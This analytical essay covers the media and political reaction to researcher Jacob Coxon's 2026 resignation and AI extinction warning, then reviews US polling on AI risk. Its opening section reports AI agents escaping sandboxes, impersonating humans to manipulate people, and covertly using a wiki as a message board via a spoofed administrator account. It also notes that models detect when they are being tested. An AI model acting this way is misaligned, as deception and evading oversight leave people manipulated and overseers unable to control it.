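On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI might kill everyone. Within a week the subject was leading American evening newscasts. His case shows reporters, politicians and critics working out in public how seriously to take an alarming claim about AI and the person making it.

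### The incidents that came first

Coxon's warning followed a summer of bad news about AI agents. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and did things nobody had authorized. One was the July attack on Hugging Face. In another, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to try to manipulate people.

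The third incident became public only a few days before Coxon resigned, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. From May 26 they made some of their edits from an account they had created to look like an administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e" in the username.

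Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person with rebellious intentions. That's a fair complaint, since the agents may only have been trying to finish the work OpenAI had given them. But it isn't very reassuring, because an agent that impersonates people to finish its work is still doing something its developers didn't want and failed to prevent.

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

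### From a post on X to the evening news

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...", and added that this was not a marketing stunt.

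*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also summarizes the less dramatic parts of Coxon's argument. He thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate for the pressure they were under. In his view, researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

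The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

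Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held much the same view. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, according to the software blog *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The blog complains that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

Coxon became famous almost immediately. He had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and by Wednesday, September 9, he had a Wikipedia article. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mentions interviews with *Wired*, *Time* and Axios, and reports that he had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow. He told Bret Baier on Fox News that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", because an arms race would be disastrous. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI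 development. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The following Monday, September 14, NBC's morning program *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!" Its co-host Savannah Guthrie said the country's leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. That evening ABC and NBC led their newscasts with the subject. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accuses them of echoing "hysterical fears" and praises CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site devoted to criticizing the news media, so his judgment of their tone is partisan. But he also calls AI the "consensus top story", which suggests the three networks agreed about its importance.

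On September 15, ABC's David Muir opened *World News Tonight* with President Trump "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI" while three leading AI companies agreed that it was time to slow down. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

### How the claims changed as people repeated them

Coxon and Hubinger were talking about different periods. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means by about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" means by about 2036. Hubinger's reply supported the point that insiders took extinction seriously, but his 10% did not apply to Coxon's date. The paddo blog merged the two claims, reporting Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". The left-wing British outlet Novara Media gave Coxon the longer period in the headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill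 Us All Within a Decade’*, although the article quoted him correctly.

Muir attributed the 10% estimate to "a former AI researcher", but it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led the relevant research. The mistake made the warning sound weaker than it was, because viewers can more easily dismiss someone who has quit than the person whose job is to solve the problem.

Another mistake made Coxon sound more experienced than he was. Fortune ran *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, under a headline about what Coxon saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had been at Anthropic for four months. The article's summary also said that 100 million people had seen his posts, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

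Reporters make small errors like these on any busy story. But a reader who wanted to know how likely extinction was, by when, and according to whom could easily have got all three wrong.

### Reasons to believe Coxon and reasons to doubt him

Coxon gave up money to leave. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left two months short. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Anthropic had filed in June to sell shares to the public, after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion, so his shares may well have been worth a lot. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November and got the shares as well.

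The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. He may still have had a financial interest in the subject, because he owned shares in OpenAI. Talk of powerful AI might raise their value, and a pause in development would probably lower it, so it's hard to say whether he stood to gain or lose by speaking up. The critic Karl Bode thinks Coxon had already made "a small fortune" by then. Even if that's true, people with that much money don't usually give up shares in a company that is about to go public.

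Critics made more of how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Bode (2026) says in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that four months is barely long enough to learn about the lunch menu. Tenbarge (2026) puts it at about six weeks, "or at most a few months", in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. This is a reasonable objection to anything he said about Anthropic's culture, but a weaker one to his account of what AI researchers believe, because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o. His age matters even less, since many of the people who build frontier models are young and nobody has experience of superintelligence.

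Bode also complains that Coxon offered "zero evidence", and Coxon partly conceded this. He acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believed, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His firsthand observations were more modest. For example, he said that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact" of working with them.

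"Whistleblower", the word Axios used in its headline, doesn't fit him very well, because a whistleblower usually reveals wrongdoing that an organization has hidden, and Coxon drew attention to opinions that his bosses had already published. Gizmodo called him a "Doomlord", and The Information, more mildly, called him a "doomsayer" in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), called him a researcher. Coxon disliked being called a "doomer" and told *Time* that the word was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives had said in public.

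Coxon claimed that people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and that they are right. His colleagues' replies are very strong evidence for the first claim, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton had little to gain by embarrassing their employer. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for people who work in corporate communications, treats their agreement with him as a bigger problem for Anthropic than the resignation. That agreement is much weaker evidence for the second claim, because close colleagues may share the same mistakes.

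*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) raised a different objection, that the researcher failed to say what people were supposed to do. He had called for international cooperation the day before on Fox News, but that is something for governments to do and is little help to individual readers of *Fortune*.

### The public relations firm

On September 24 the technology site Pirate Wires reported that the public relations firm DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represented many prominent advocates of AI safety. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a copy of the site's announcement, posted to the conservative forum Free Republic. According to the announcement, one source with direct knowledge also said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence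 Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon going public.

Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organization. Pirate Wires presented its findings, which were mostly claims from unnamed sources, as contradicting this. RedState, a conservative news site, ran the story the next day under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026).

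If the sources were right, the timing of the firm's involvement matters a good deal. A person whose post reaches 100 million views overnight gets more requests than they can answer, and might accept a publicist's help on the second day without having planned anything. But the claim about Soares, if true, and the *Journal* exclusive, which was never secret, both suggest planning before the post went up.

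Planning wouldn't make the warning false or insincere. People who want to change public policy generally try to get on television, and companies do the same for their products with much larger budgets. But Coxon was asking the public to trust his account of what insiders believe, and if his denial about who was helping him was untrue, that would be a reason to trust him less. Hubinger's statement would be unaffected, since he made it publicly under his own name.

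The report also fits badly with the popular theory that the AI industry staged the affair, because the firm's clients wanted to slow the industry down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the AI companies were "in full panic" about public dislike of AI even before Anthropic's staff spoke out, which doesn't suggest a successful marketing campaign. The suspicion had a reasonable basis, however. In June, On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* had examined how Anthropic marketed itself as the "good guy" of AI and how that image seemed to be raising its valuation.

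### Critics on the left and the right

Bode, who writes mostly about technology policy and corporate power, accuses the press of "lazy journalism" that serves the rich. He thinks doomsday talk makes software look more capable than it is, prepares the way for laws that protect big companies, and distracts people from worse problems, such as the Trump administration's dismissal of cybersecurity officials. He says reporters like such stories because they attract clicks "without actually challenging wealth and power".

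Part of Bode's attack targets a claim Coxon doesn't appear to have made. Bode says Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient", or become conscious. In his posts, Coxon described a danger that AI would improve itself and escape human control in the coming years, which wouldn't require it to be conscious. Bode is more persuasive when he lists what reporters could have asked about and didn't, such as the companies' abandoned climate goals.

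Bode also takes a later Fox News appearance as a sign that Coxon isn't a reliable narrator. In it, Coxon said Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China and agreed with him that doomsday scenarios about global warming were "overplayed". Coxon may equally have been flattering Trump, who could make the deal he wanted, and either way readers learn very little about AI from the remarks.

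Tenbarge, whose newsletter covers culture and politics, calls the affair a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Jeff Jarvis is less interested in the money than in the executives' ideology, which he thinks is the real story. In the essay that Downes quotes, Jarvis calls the executives "überwealthy zealots" whose manifestos read like the work of "freeze-dried sophomores".

Bonilla, writing from the right, complained that the "Elitist Media" had launched a campaign for regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that suit it, often because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. On September 10, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) had pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Eight days later, Welborn (2026) asked *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* The Daily Wire likewise argued that only a few people gain from AI hysteria.

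Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column about the networks, makes a simpler objection: "Forecasts, not facts". It says broadcasters want to scare viewers about the future when they often struggle to report what happened yesterday. Guthrie's "Doomsday warning!" is a good example of what the columnist dislikes. When she asked Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, how worried people should be, he answered, "Extremely worried." But leading developers had in fact called for a slowdown, and it would have been odd for a news program to leave that out.

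Bode and Bonilla disagree about almost everything else, but both suspect that big AI companies want laws that protect them. Bonilla is worried that alarm will lead to too much regulation, while Bode expects that no regulation in the public interest will ever pass. Their agreement is weak evidence, because each was repeating a complaint about the press that he also makes on other subjects. What Bonilla calls a "campaign" also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that rival newsrooms often follow one another.

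The disagreement didn't follow party lines very closely. Cruz and Trump are both Republicans, but one found the risk frightening and the other called it a hoax. Fox News gave Coxon a respectful interview and later published a column scolding other networks for their alarm. On the left, Novara Media reported his warning without mockery three days before Tenbarge dismissed it.

### Why this warning spread

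More senior people had said much the same thing before. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post had more than 115 million by the evening after it went up and 169 million by September 13.

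Sharma's case is the most useful comparison, because he had left the same company seven months earlier. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was the public's mood. Polls showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict them. By September, people who resented the industry for raising their electricity bills were ready to hear that it was also dangerous.

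This is plausible, but several other things had changed since February. The agents' escapes had become public, more than a thousand employees had signed a letter, and Coxon's colleagues backed him within a day. Coxon told Wired that his success was "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the escapes. He may also have written better posts. With one success and one near miss, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

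Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, an information cascade, in which people copy one another's judgments instead of using their own. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each reader has a two-thirds chance of judging correctly on their own whether a warning is sound. The first two readers find it convincing and share it. The third finds it unconvincing, but reasons that two judgments outweigh one and shares it anyway. Every later reader is in the same position, so a hundred million people might pass the warning on although only the first two relied on their own judgment. If the warning were unsound, this would still happen one time in nine, because that is the chance that the first two readers were both wrong.

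A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count gives almost no evidence about whether Coxon was right. It also doesn't measure how many people agreed with him, since some people viewed his posts to laugh at them.

Powerful people seem to have influenced television coverage more than the view count did. Coxon's posts had passed 100 million views by September 9, but the evening newscasts that Bonilla criticized came five days later, when the companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. The next night, Muir introduced the story by setting the president against the companies. This fits Hallin's idea that coverage follows disagreement among powerful people, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because NBC News and Fox had run stories about Coxon before the companies spoke.

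Boundary-work explains less of what happened. The resignation of Coxon, an unknown 27-year-old, caused a bigger stir than the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the opposite of what we would expect if credentials decided who got a hearing. Critics tried to discredit Coxon by pointing to his age and his four months at Anthropic, but he still got airtime. It probably helped that Hubinger had the credentials Coxon lacked.

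The case shows that by September 2026 a warning of human extinction could lead an American network's evening news and win sympathy from senators of both parties. It can't show how often that happens. People study Coxon's resignation because it spread, and by Lichtenberg's count at least four comparable warnings since 2023 had much less effect. The case also doesn't show that the journalists who covered Coxon believed him, since reporters can quote a warning they think is silly.

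The case is also an awkward test of attitudes to the rapid-progress view. Anyone who fears that AI could kill everyone by 2030 must think it could become extremely powerful by then. But much of the argument in September was about Coxon's motives, the companies' motives and the tone of newscasts, and people could follow it without learning why anyone expects AI to improve so quickly.

### What speaking up cost

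Coxon gave up his job and some shares voluntarily, before the public had reacted. He then received both fame and abuse. Bode captioned his photograph "nice hat, dude", and Pirate Wires investigated his publicist. But he told Wired that he might become an independent commentator or work for an organization that audits AI companies, and Gizmodo wrote that he almost certainly had more choices than the week before.

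His colleagues' behavior reveals more about life inside the industry. Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with Coxon under their own names while still working for the company he had just attacked, and their chief executive then said he mostly agreed too. At Anthropic, at least, fearing that AI might kill everyone doesn't seem to have been an embarrassing opinion, though quitting over it was unusual.

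The journalists who covered the warning drew criticism from both directions. Bode called their work a "collaborative work of fiction", and the Fox News column singled out Guthrie and Muir by name. Network anchors have heard complaints like these for decades, so this looks more like the usual criticism of a big story than a special penalty for covering AI. The critics were also reacting to how alarmed the journalists sounded, and would have had much less to object to if a reporter had calmly told viewers that AI might soon do most office work.

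### After September

Coxon's own story stayed in the news for about two and a half weeks. The first week's coverage was mostly about his warning, and by September 18 conservative writers were asking who had organized it. On September 24, Bode was already writing about the coverage in the past tense. He mocked *The New York Times* for telling listeners that Coxon's "rebellion" would change everything. "Spoiler: nothing changed," he wrote, since no law had passed and no company had slowed down. Sixteen days is very little time to pass a law, but he was right that the excitement had not led to any immediate restraint.

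Discussion of the subject continued without Coxon at the center. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were still arguing about how society should respond if AI begins to automate AI research, and mathematicians were considering a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists would have discussed both anyway, so neither shows that a general audience stayed interested. We would need to count that autumn's articles to establish whether newsrooms gave the danger more space in early December than in August.

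## What opinion polls show about the public

In a poll released on September 30, 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In June, only 1% of likely voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country. Both results could be right, because people can fear something and rarely think about it. Pollsters have asked people about their fear of AI much more often than about how fast they expect it to improve or how important they consider it compared with other issues. Most of these polls cover only the United States.

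### How much progress people expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *The AI expectations gap*, which the company published in October, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff who responded expected it would. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they seem to disagree mainly about how fast it will improve.

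The staff may know something the public doesn't, because they work with models before release. But many also own shares in the company, and those most hopeful about AI may have been the most likely to respond. A 39% share is a large minority, but the question is only a rough test of the rapid-progress view, since an AI could make one great discovery and still be bad at most office work.

A better-known comparison, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found a similar gap on a different question. In 2024, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The question doesn't measure how much progress either group expected, because someone who thinks AGI is three years away and dreads it would give the same answer as someone who thinks AI will never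 be useful for much.

In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI minds, the median American respondent expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, within five years, and one in five thought it already existed. So the public doesn't always assume that dramatic developments are far away. But an AI could be sentient without being especially clever, and people usually give a number when asked, even if they have never thought about the question.

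Other questions give indirect evidence. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is a judgment about the past, but people whom AI has already surprised may be more willing to believe it will surprise them again. The poll also found that 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%, in the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

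People can expect job losses without expecting AGI, since simpler machines have replaced workers for centuries. Many also seem to think the disruption will affect other people, not them. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), an Echelon Insights poll of 1,012 likely voters, asked whether AI would make their own lives better or worse. A quarter said it would not affect their lives at all, which is hard to reconcile with expecting machines to do most intellectual work soon.

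Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* reports that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. One of the few questions a pollster has repeated for years is YouGov's, which asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Because the question sets no date, someone who expects this in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2300 would both say yes.

### How many people fear AI

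In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

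The second question made people choose, so many of the 52% may have worried about agents too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS also found that respondents were optimistic about scientific advances and preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Given four options, Quinnipiac's respondents also favored having companies slow down (47%) over having them stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety (30%).

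In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Seventeen percent were "almost certain" of it, while 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Forty-eight percent thought AI was advanced enough that developers should pause.

Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, so the suspicion common among journalists and critics in September was a minority view among the public. Trust in the industry doesn't explain this, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust a company may still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous, and may take the admission as another reason for distrust.

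Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the fear. In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. People who had not used AI in the past month were the most pessimistic, with 54% expecting a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid using it. But 47% of adults under 30 also expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of those over 65, although far more of the younger group had heard a great deal about AI.

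People's fears also depend on which part of life they are asked about. Annenberg found that 69% expected AI to harm privacy and 58% expected it to harm employment. In its previous survey, in February and March, 57% expected AI to help medical research and only 16% expected it to do harm there. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That single answer combines all these areas and is weak evidence of what people think about extinction.

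### Differences between the parties

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, though the size of the gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, but the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. The gap was a little wider on whether to pause AI, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favored.

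YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

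Republicans may have followed the lead of President Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax on September 15, but the gap between the parties existed before then. In Annenberg's summer poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while the parties were only five points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about government regulation, on which the parties differed long before chatbots existed.

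Concern that AI will cause the end of humanity has become more partisan since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives shared it. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise among liberals is surprising given Transformer's complaint that the left refuses to engage with AI, and the finding that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. Ordinary liberals may have become worried without much influence from the outlets they read, or those outlets may have changed since the study ended in 2024.

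About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the poll, says Republicans gave more weight to competing with China and Democrats gave more weight to the environment.

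### Why similar questions get different answers

In polls since 2023, the share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI has ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Some of this range reflects changes in opinion, but the polls also asked quite different questions.

| What the pollster asked about | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
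| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | About 67% |
| Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, 2023 | 46% |
| Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, March 2026 | 41% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |

The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the political magazine The Argument. That figure includes only voters who thought extinction was likely. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could tell Politico that it is moderate, Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely, without contradicting themselves.

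A person can agree with Quinnipiac that AI "could" potentially threaten human survival while thinking the danger is remote. YouGov's wording, that AI "will" cause the end of the human race, sounds more like a prediction. In YouGov's 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned about this and 27% somewhat concerned. A follow-up found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

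Even the YouGov question has two meanings. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it may be about how concerned people are given how likely they think extinction is. But respondents may instead take it to be about how much extinction would bother them. Nearly everyone should be very concerned in that second sense, so "very concerned" is weak evidence that a respondent expects extinction.

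Naming AI may also affect the answer. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% of Americans were concerned. Anybody who feared that AI would end humanity should have said yes, since AI is a technology. The lower figure may mean that people didn't think of AI unless the question mentioned it. Undecided people may also explain part of the gap, because about 14% of YouGov's respondents gave neither answer, compared with only about 2% of Quinnipiac's.

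Echelon's poll for Puck provides a clearer example. Echelon asked the same voters about two data centers that companies might build in their community. When the data center would "power digital services", such as online searches and video streaming, 35% supported it and 53% opposed it. When it would "power artificial intelligence", 27% supported it and 62% opposed it.

Polls that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement such as "AI could wipe out humanity" probably overstate how many believe it, because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 60% did. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57%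 did. Some people must have been prepared to agree with either statement.

Most of the September questions avoided agreement bias by offering a scale or a choice between alternatives. The Puck poll was more vulnerable to it, because it asked voters whether each of six criticisms of data centers was true or false. More voters said "true" than "false" for all six. For example, 48% thought data centers increase local taxes, 23% thought they don't, and 29% were unsure. Agreement bias can't explain everything, because the same voters were mostly unimpressed by six arguments in favor of data centers. The most convincing argument, about tax revenue for schools and roads, persuaded 42%. But the voters had just read the six criticisms, which may have made them more skeptical.

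A poll entirely about AI can have a similar effect. By the time an interviewer has asked about jobs, guardrails and rogue agents, a person who rarely thinks about AI has spent several minutes considering what might go wrong with it. Quinnipiac's 73% is still informative, because people who found the idea of AI threatening humanity absurd could have said so, and only 11% were not concerned at all. But these effects suggest that the figure mostly counts people who accept the danger as a real possibility, and that probably far fewer expect it to happen.

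### Where AI ranks among other issues

Echelon also asked the voters in its June poll to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16 in random order. Cost of living was the first or second choice of 46%, political corruption of 29%, and jobs and the economy of 23%. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, for a combined 4%, the same as taxes and drug abuse.

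When Echelon Insights (2025) asked the same question the previous October, AI wasn't on the list, and 5% of voters picked "something else" as their first or second choice. After the pollster added AI, 6% did, so those who picked AI in June probably hadn't previously chosen "something else" to mean AI. A list can remind people of an issue they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. This is a stricter test of salience because people have to think of AI without being reminded of it. An issue that millions of people would rank fifth can still score badly if nobody ranks it first.

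AI outranks some issues that have dominated American elections, even though almost nobody names it as their main concern. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. In the Puck poll, AI also came ahead of guns and abortion, which had 2% each, but behind climate change, which had 6%.

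Polls in which people choose from a list of issues probably understate how much they care about AI's effects. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. On Echelon's list, he might well choose "jobs and the economy". Someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill might choose "cost of living". RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 21% named job losses.

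In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the difference may not be real. Believing that extinction was likely seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter considered AI a leading issue.

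Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how sharply opinion would turn against Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. This explanation is reasonable, but there are others. The question about extinction gave no date, so some voters may have been thinking of the distant future. Other voters may feel they can do nothing about the danger. Theusch, who brought up the *Terminator* films himself, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

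Voters may also see little point in basing a vote on AI if they expect neither party to handle it well. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

Some people who call extinction likely may not believe it, since someone who expected AI to kill their children would presumably rank it above taxes. They may have picked an answer to get to the next question, or to express a general dislike of AI. If so, The Argument's 27% overstates belief in extinction, and the 6% is a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously enough to act on it.

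### Whether opinion changed in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the television coverage that followed gave pollsters a reason to ask about AI. But a poll taken afterwards can show whether the coverage changed anyone's mind only if the same pollster had asked the same question before. Neither the two-thirds in Politico's poll nor the 73% in Quinnipiac's shows a change by itself.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm than good, a share Quinnipiac called "little changed" from March. This is good evidence that the month's news didn't greatly change people's general feelings about AI, but the question is a poor measure of whether they believed the warnings. Coxon said that superintelligence might kill everyone, and a person could believe him completely and still expect a chatbot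 to help with everyday tasks such as planning meals.

AP-NORC's 64% on the speed of development also looks unremarkable. A Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. A May poll for *The Economist* found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These polls used different samples and methods, so they don't establish that concern fell by seven points over the summer. But if the September news had caused a very large shift, the late-September figure would probably have been higher than May's.

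YouGov's evidence suggests more movement. In the headline on its September 18–21 poll, YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly", and concern about AI ending humanity had risen 19 points among liberals since 2023. Many new models were released in that time, so the recent month of alarming news may not account for all of the rise. Part of it may have come in 2025, when YouGov found that concern about extinction was higher than it had been that March. Among conservatives, concern in September 2026 was about the same as in 2023, so if Coxon's warning raised their concern at all, it only made up for an earlier decline.

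A better test would look like the Annenberg surveys, which questioned the same 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%. Each survey had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between two such surveys is about √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 5 points. The small fall could easily be chance, and so could a small rise. If September's news had moved opinion by three points, the change would probably not have been detectable with two polls of this size.

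Over the same four months, opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the Annenberg surveys, far too large a change to be due to chance. People can evidently change their minds quickly about an issue related to AI, even while their general expectations stay the same. They may have been reacting to local campaigns or rising bills. A third interview with the same people in October could have shown whether warnings of extinction had a comparable effect.

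Attitudes had also been fairly stable for some time before September. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier, and 9% were more excited. Opinion has changed more over a longer period. Since 2020, Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The share choosing AI's potential fell over the same period, as did the share who weren't sure, though by somewhat less.

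AI did not become the public's main concern after ABC and NBC led their evening newscasts with warnings about it. Less than three weeks later, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), a poll from October 2–5, found that inflation was still the top issue, as it had been for four years, and that more people than ever chose it. AI could have risen from near the bottom of the list to the middle without changing that result. If the coverage made AI a higher priority for the public, the effect was too small to displace inflation.

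### Other countries

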